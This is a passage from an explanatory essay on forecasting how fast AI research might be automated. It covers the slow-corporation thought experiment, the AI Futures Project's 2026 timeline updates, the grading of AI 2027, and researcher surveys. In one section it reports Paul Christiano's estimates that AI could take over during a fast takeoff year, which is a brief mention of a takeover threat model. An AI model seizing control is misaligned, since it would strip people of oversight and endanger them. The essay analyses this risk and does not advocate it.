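| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chip-years in total | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| Chip-years per year of a researcher's work | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

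NormalCorp stands for a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp stands for the same company with 200,000 AI researchers who each think 50 times as fast as a person.

Greenblatt, who did most of the writing, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved, which would make its progress at least ten times as fast. AutomatedCorp's labour improves on NormalCorp's by a similar amount, so he expects at least another factor of ten, and his best guess is 20. Someone who agrees that SlowCorp would be far slower, but thinks AutomatedCorp would be only slightly faster than NormalCorp, has to explain why today's companies happen to be at the point where extra labour stops helping much.

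The comparison allows for the difficulty of coordinating many people. Staff numbers rise fivefold in the move up from SlowCorp and 50-fold in the move to AutomatedCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland treat these as roughly equal gains, because 5 to the power of 0.7 and 50 to the power of 0.3 are both a little over 3. Combined with the 50-fold difference in time, each move multiplies effective labour by about 150 to 160, before counting differences in talent.

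The main objection comes from the difference in the table's last row. A researcher at SlowCorp has far more computing power than anyone could use well, while one at AutomatedCorp has very little. Greenblatt and Lifland compare the problem to growing wheat. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water would lose most of its crop, but one with a hundred times as much would gain little.

In the research formula with computing power and labour as inputs, the companies' relative speeds depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution, σ. The figures here are based on equal weights for the inputs and a pace of progress proportional to research effort. If σ is 1, SlowCorp is about 12 times slower than NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp is about 13 times faster, which is close to Greenblatt's symmetrical guess. If σ is 0.5, SlowCorp is about 78 times slower, but AutomatedCorp is not quite twice as fast.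 A very slow SlowCorp therefore doesn't imply a very fast AutomatedCorp. One of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ is below 0.5 and the other is above 1, so existing data don't settle which answer is better.

Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that we are close to such a limit. The computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years before they wrote, and progress continued, so progress can't require a very precise balance between labour and computing power. They also imagine aliens who are 50 times slower than us and no better than our median researchers. The aliens could run the same thought experiment with themselves as the normal company, and the automated company they imagined would look much like our present ones. Without evidence about where the limits lie, we shouldn't assume that we are closer to them than the aliens are.

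Readers of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* found weaknesses in both replies. One argued that the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, whose number did not rise ten-million-fold, and that researchers could hardly have developed today's reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2. Greenblatt answered that many methods found at small scale, including the transformer, still work at large scale. He added that AutomatedCorp could build smaller models and run many more experiments near their size. He estimated that this might sacrifice a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which very fast researchers could make up.

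Another reader pointed out that AI companies have adapted their methods to their staff and chips. SlowCorp would fail partly because an ordinary training run takes longer than a week, so its methods would no longer suit its resources. In a world where researchers had always been slow, they would have automated more of their work and designed training runs that finished in a day. The fair comparison is with a SlowCorp from that world, and this reader had no idea how well it would do.

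The slow corporation thought experiment is useful because it narrows a vague disagreement to σ and the scale at which experiments are informative, both of which researchers could test. It doesn't establish a speed-up of 10 or 20 times.

### Tests for an analogy

An analogy deserves more weight if the two cases share a mechanism, not just a result. In a nuclear reactor, as in AI research, each generation produces the next. But a reactor's generations are millions of times shorter, so the analogy can illustrate a threshold without predicting how abruptly AI research would cross it. In the chimpanzee case, as in AI research, a small change in design may have large effects, but no developer was deliberately looking for such changes. The slow corporation thought experiment deserves more weight because it concerns AI research itself and changes only the inputs.

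It also helps to look for an opposite analogy that fits equally well. Alexander describes the usual exchange as "reference class tennis". One person says that AI will be slow because computers took decades to become useful, and another says that it will be fast because nuclear bombs went from impossible to city-destroying in a day. He adds that AI will be like a turtle in having a hard case, and turtles are slow, but like a tiger in being dangerous, and tigers are fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a more serious counterexample to runaway feedback. The first successful office photocopier, sold from 1959, saved researchers time, including those designing better photocopiers. The technology sped up its own improvement, but this feedback loop fizzled out almost at once. Anyone who uses human brains to argue for an explosion should be able to say why AI resembles a brain more than a photocopier.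 A decent answer is that AI can do a growing share of the research, while a photocopier only did the copying, but that answer comes from studying AI and not from the analogy.

An analogy to a single case can justify widening a range of forecasts, but not picking a value within it. One case can refute a claim that something never happens, and the arrival of human brains shows that a long, steady record of slow design doesn't rule out a thousandfold increase in speed. But a forecaster would need many comparable cases, and some assurance that AI belongs among them, to say that AI research will speed up a thousandfold or that the chance of this is 40 per cent. The human case is one event, and the people citing it chose it because of how it turned out.

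Widening the range of outcomes considered is especially useful under deep uncertainty, because every model may leave out the same outcome. Planners can add an outcome and check how each policy would perform in it without agreeing on its probability. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage in a very fast takeoff. It is worth taking if the chance of such a takeoff is above 1 per cent, so people who put the chance at 5 per cent and at 40 per cent can agree to take it. An analogy may be enough to support that decision if it persuades people not to dismiss the possibility. If the precaution costs $30 billion, the threshold rises to 30 per cent, so the same two people should disagree, and the chimpanzee and photocopier analogies can't show which estimate is right.

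Analogies should widen the range of forecasts in both directions. A forecaster who adds explosive progress to the list of scenarios because of an analogy with brains should also add an early stall because of the analogy with photocopiers, and then check which policies make sense in both cases. Reporting requirements for AI companies probably would, since they impose little burden if progress stalls and are valuable if it doesn't. A policy that makes sense only if AI research becomes 20 times faster needs better evidence than an analogy.

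## Forecasters' judgements and their record

Forecasters have no agreed formula for combining growth equations, benchmark trends, simulations and analogies, so they decide how much weight to give each and change the weights when something surprises them. The AI Futures Project published three updates in 2026 that explain these decisions in unusual detail.

### Three updates in 2026

The group forecasts three milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI that programs so well that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks.

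The table gives the dates by which two of the group's members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, saw a 50 per cent chance of an Automated Coder.

| Forecast made in 2026 | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Most of the evidence behind the April change came from METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, report that METR's new set of tasks showed faster growth and that newly tested models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80 per cent reliability, from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, the lower requirement alone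 brings the milestone forward by about six months.

In August Kokotajlo used a simple calculation from coding uplift, which Lifland and colleagues had just added to their methods. It gave a date of May 2028, but his final median was six months earlier. He put 80 per cent of his probability between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's equivalent range ran from June 2027 to October 2070, although they had built the model together and were looking at the same data.

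The November update was much larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, name METR's assessment of Anthropic as the biggest single influence on it. METR's estimates imply that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast by November. In August, even the group's most aggressive model forecast had given this less than a 4 per cent chance, and Kokotajlo had put even odds on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In November, all the authors thought one would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down, and they put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

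They used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending recent gains in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the research speed-up gained per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
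| Extending staff's own estimates of their productivity | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date has the weakest support. The group reached it by discarding nearly all of the model's runs and taking METR's estimate as given. But when a measurement seems very unlikely under a model, either the measurement or the model could be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a true speed-up of 1.7 or more a 4 per cent chance. An assessment would report such a figure 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 15 per cent of the time if it weren't. Given that report, the forecaster should raise the chance to about 18 per cent. Anyone who goes much higher is trusting the measurement over the model. That may be sensible, but then the model's forecast for the following months also deserves less trust. The group looked for what had gone wrong in the model and reached no strong conclusions.

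### From AI research to every field

A superhuman AI researcher would not necessarily be a superhuman lawyer or biologist. In the AI Futures Model, more AI research is enough to produce those other abilities. Kokotajlo's reasoning, given in the discussion *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), is that he expects automated research to quickly remove current weaknesses, including AI's need for huge amounts of data, and to produce systems that learn fast from any kind of experience.

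Tadepalli objects that METR's assessment provides no evidence for the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that matches experts in other fields, a step many sceptics expect to be slow. Suppose METR's report raises someone's estimate of the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 from 30 to 60 per cent. If they see a 70 per cent chance that AI would then match experts in other fields before the year ended, their forecast for both, found by multiplying the two chances, rises from 21 to 42 per cent. Someone who puts that second chance at 10 per cent goes from 3 to 6 per cent. Both should raise their forecasts, but they still differ by a factor of seven. The second chance is especially important because little of the year may remain. If the superhuman AI researcher arrived in September, AI would have only about four months to reach expert level in every other field.

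Tadepalli finds a delay plausible but says he hasn't studied the question enough to settle it. Better evidence would come from fields where computers can't check the answers. If models trained mainly on code and mathematics also became much better at judgement, that would support Kokotajlo's view. METR's finding in November that models were weaker at judgement than at coding slightly supports the sceptics' view.

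*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) likewise separates the date of full automation from what happens afterwards. The assessment strongly persuaded Davidson that AI research will be automated sooner than he had thought, but only moderately raised his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion. It counts against the view that extra research labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster, but it doesn't test the view he finds more plausible, that a shortage of computing power would cap progress at several times today's pace. He thinks the question "could still go either way".

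### Grading *AI 2027*

The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes roughly two years of steady progress and then a takeoff during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that by the end of 2025 the quantities the scenario predicted had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of predicted progress takes about 18 months. In July they raised the figure to about 75 per cent after more data came in, and the August update put it at 70 to 90 per cent.

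The single score averages over large differences between predictions. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, the scenario predicted 85 per cent by mid-2025, and the best model got 74.5. Time horizons grew at 104 per cent of the pace in a central run of the group's 2025 model, but at only 66 per cent of the pace in the graph it had published, which contained an error. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories also changes the score, giving a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84.

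A writer on the blog Second Thoughts argued that the most important item was how much AI speeds up AI research, which had scored only 17 per cent. The *AI 2027* team replied that they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so most of the shortfall came from a mistaken starting point rather than slower growth. In a harsher comparison, Naam later found that the time horizons in *AI 2027* at 80 per cent reliability were 111 times as long as those OpenAI found on its own research work, and 114 times as long as those Google found.

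Progress can be slower than *AI 2027* describes without the team's overall forecast having been too fast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the scenario followed the year Kokotajlo considered most likely, but most of the team had later medians. The article suggests thinking of the scenario as faster than about 80 per cent of the outcomes they expected.

The score provides very little evidence about takeoff, because a scenario with the same predictions for 2025 and a permanent stall in 2027 would have scored the same. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if everything continued at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 per cent, the same arithmetic gives about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Both calculations stretch the takeoff year by the same factor as the years before it, but the length of takeoff depends on a feedback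 loop that had barely started in 2025.

### Who underestimated AI

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider group of forecasts with about 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in general forecasting tournaments, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

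The largest errors concerned mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium problems. AI did so in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, he predicted a score of 32 per cent for the end of 2026, more than most forecasters expected. The best score was 94 per cent by September.

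Forecasters have so far predicted AI's effect on the wider economy fairly well, but the speed of AI progress poorly. Most, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on employment or national output by this point, although they underestimated AI companies' revenue.

The many errors on speed may come from only a few separate mistakes. Todd says a big reason for his errors was uncertainty about whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. If other forecasters faced the same uncertainty, one wrong guess about that trend would have made their forecasts of mathematics, coding and revenue all too low. The record is a good reason to distrust forecasts of an imminent AI slowdown that are based only on how extraordinary the recent pace seems, but it can't show that forecasts of a later explosion are also too cautious.

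### Views in November 2026

Paul Christiano, who had long argued against Yudkowsky that AI progress would be continuous, now thinks it could be extremely fast. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers did not slow down. He thought the risk of AI taking over during that year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if companies moved at full speed. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Christiano's view as a 50 per cent chance of disaster if companies press ahead, not limited to that year. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

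Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Besides progress in mathematics, he cites METR's assessment and reports from OpenAI and Anthropic. In OpenAI's report, the tenth of its researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. These figures don't measure how much the researchers gained from that use.

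In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50 per cent. He thinks many people who changed their minds after METR's assessment should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described what was happening. If he is right, less new evidence had arrived in November than the size of the change in views suggests.

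In his discussion with Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that software improvements alone would produce an enormous acceleration within three years, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50 per cent. They agreed that this gap was not huge and that society needs a plan either way. Evidence four times as likely if such an acceleration is coming as if it isn't would raise a 20 per cent estimate to 50 per cent. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, and Tadepalli also thinks superintelligence in 2027 is unlikely.

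### Interviews with AI researchers

Public forecasters are an unusual group, so researchers have also questioned people who build AI. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to be interviewed in August and September 2025. They interviewed the 25 who agreed for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, and nine were academics. The others came from elsewhere in industry and from nonprofits.

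Twenty of the 25 people interviewed called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Eleven people mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate.

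People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Both groups generally said their colleagues agreed with them. Company researchers have better evidence because they see unreleased systems, but people who already believe in rapid progress may also be more likely to take those jobs. Academics described the opposite pressure, since talk of an intelligence explosion could make them look like cranks.

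The interviews are more useful for understanding why researchers disagree than for estimating how many hold each view. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or recommendations, and seven had written papers on related subjects. Field and colleagues also used Claude to classify some of the answers. Several participants independently brought up task length as a sign of progress, often citing METR, and one said that if the trend held, "you can put it on a calendar".

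### A pilot study of faster AI research

METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to find out which evidence would change forecasters' minds. They asked eight people with AI forecasting experience and ten superforecasters about a threefold acceleration. They defined this as effective compute growing as much in a two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018.

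| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

This result would bring the groups much closer together, almost entirely because the superforecasters would change their minds. If AI beat people on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, the forecasts of both groups would hardly change, since many participants already expected this by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the study would consider a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters would remain much more doubtful.

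The groups disagreed far more about effects on society. METR asked about events such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median forecast was above 18 per cent for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration raised both groups' forecasts but didn't close the gap. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI could do nearly everything people can. The superforecasters were split on that, and expected physical obstacles and human intervention to prevent the most extreme results.

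The study had only 18 participants, so a few unusual answers could change these medians, and answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude. Even so, it suggests that better measurements of AI research could settle much of the disagreement about speed while resolving little of the disagreement about effect.

### Gaps in the methods

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole field for RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed and checked it. They found that influential forecasting models lack independent testing, that leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years, and that outsiders cannot continuously track what the newest systems can do.

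Forecasters also have too few forecasts with known outcomes to show whether their probabilities are reliable. Suppose one forecaster's "20 per cent" events happen 20 per cent of the time and another's happen 40 per cent of the time. Telling the two apart with a 5 per cent chance of error either way would take about 50 independent forecasts, and an intelligence explosion can provide only one.

Forecasts can also depend heavily on which milestone the question names. In a large survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers' median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047. Their median for the full automation of labour was 69 years later, in 2116, although that question also involves deployment.

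### Scenarios, distributions and indicators

Scenarios are one of three main ways forecasters handle deep uncertainty. A scenario such as *AI 2027* follows one path in detail, so planners can test policies against it and readers can check its early predictions. But a vivid story can seem more likely than it is, so planners need several with very different outcomes. Sarma and colleagues compare this use of scenarios with military planning, which prepares for serious contingencies before anyone agrees how likely they are.

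A probability distribution shows how likely a forecaster considers each outcome, which matters when precautions are expensive. Lifland's August range of more than 43 years covers far more possibilities than any single scenario. But someone has to choose how to weight those possibilities, and a wide range from one model can still leave out what another model predicts. Publishing several forecasters' distributions side by side shows this disagreement, which an average can hide.

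Indicators let people who disagree now say what would change their minds later. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners reconsider slow forecasts if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. METR's pilot study offers a way to choose such indicators, because people on both sides learn little from a result they already expect, such as success on RE-Bench. An indicator also needs an exact definition. Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent for August counts work that AI did with only high-level supervision, which two companies could easily define differently. An indicator must also leave enough time to act, which is difficult if progress is already accelerating when it appears.

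### Whether agreement is independent evidence

By late 2026, most forecasts had moved towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues consider this shift more convincing because it appears across independent methods, but the forecasters behind those methods often use the same information. METR's assessment of Anthropic influenced the AI Futures Project, Patel and Davidson. Mowshowitz discusses Christiano's new predictions among the responses to that assessment, and Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, cites Christiano's interview as a further reason to shorten his own forecast. METR's assessment relied on data from one company, which redacted much of the evidence.

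Counting these forecasts as separate evidence would be a serious mistake. Suppose someone gives an early explosion a 20 per cent chance, then hears five forecasters predict one, each citing evidence that is three times as likely if they are right as if they are wrong. The chance rises to about 98 per cent if all five have different evidence, but only to about 43 per cent if they all read the same report.

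Real forecasters fall between these cases. They bring different models and experience to the same report, and may notice different errors in it. When they reach different conclusions, as Kokotajlo and Erdil do, their disagreement shows how much the conclusions depend on assumptions that the report doesn't test. Todd's comparison shows that forecasters can all predict progress that is too slow, so shared sources don't necessarily bias forecasts towards early dates.

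The agreement in November is therefore decent evidence that AI research is being automated quickly, but not much stronger than the reports from METR and the AI companies it is based on. It is weaker evidence about superhuman AI across nearly all cognitive work, where forecasters add their own assumptions, and weaker still about effects on society, where METR's pilot study found no agreement. A similar assessment inside OpenAI or Google, by people who hadn't worked on the first one, would add more evidence than another dozen forecasts based on Anthropic.
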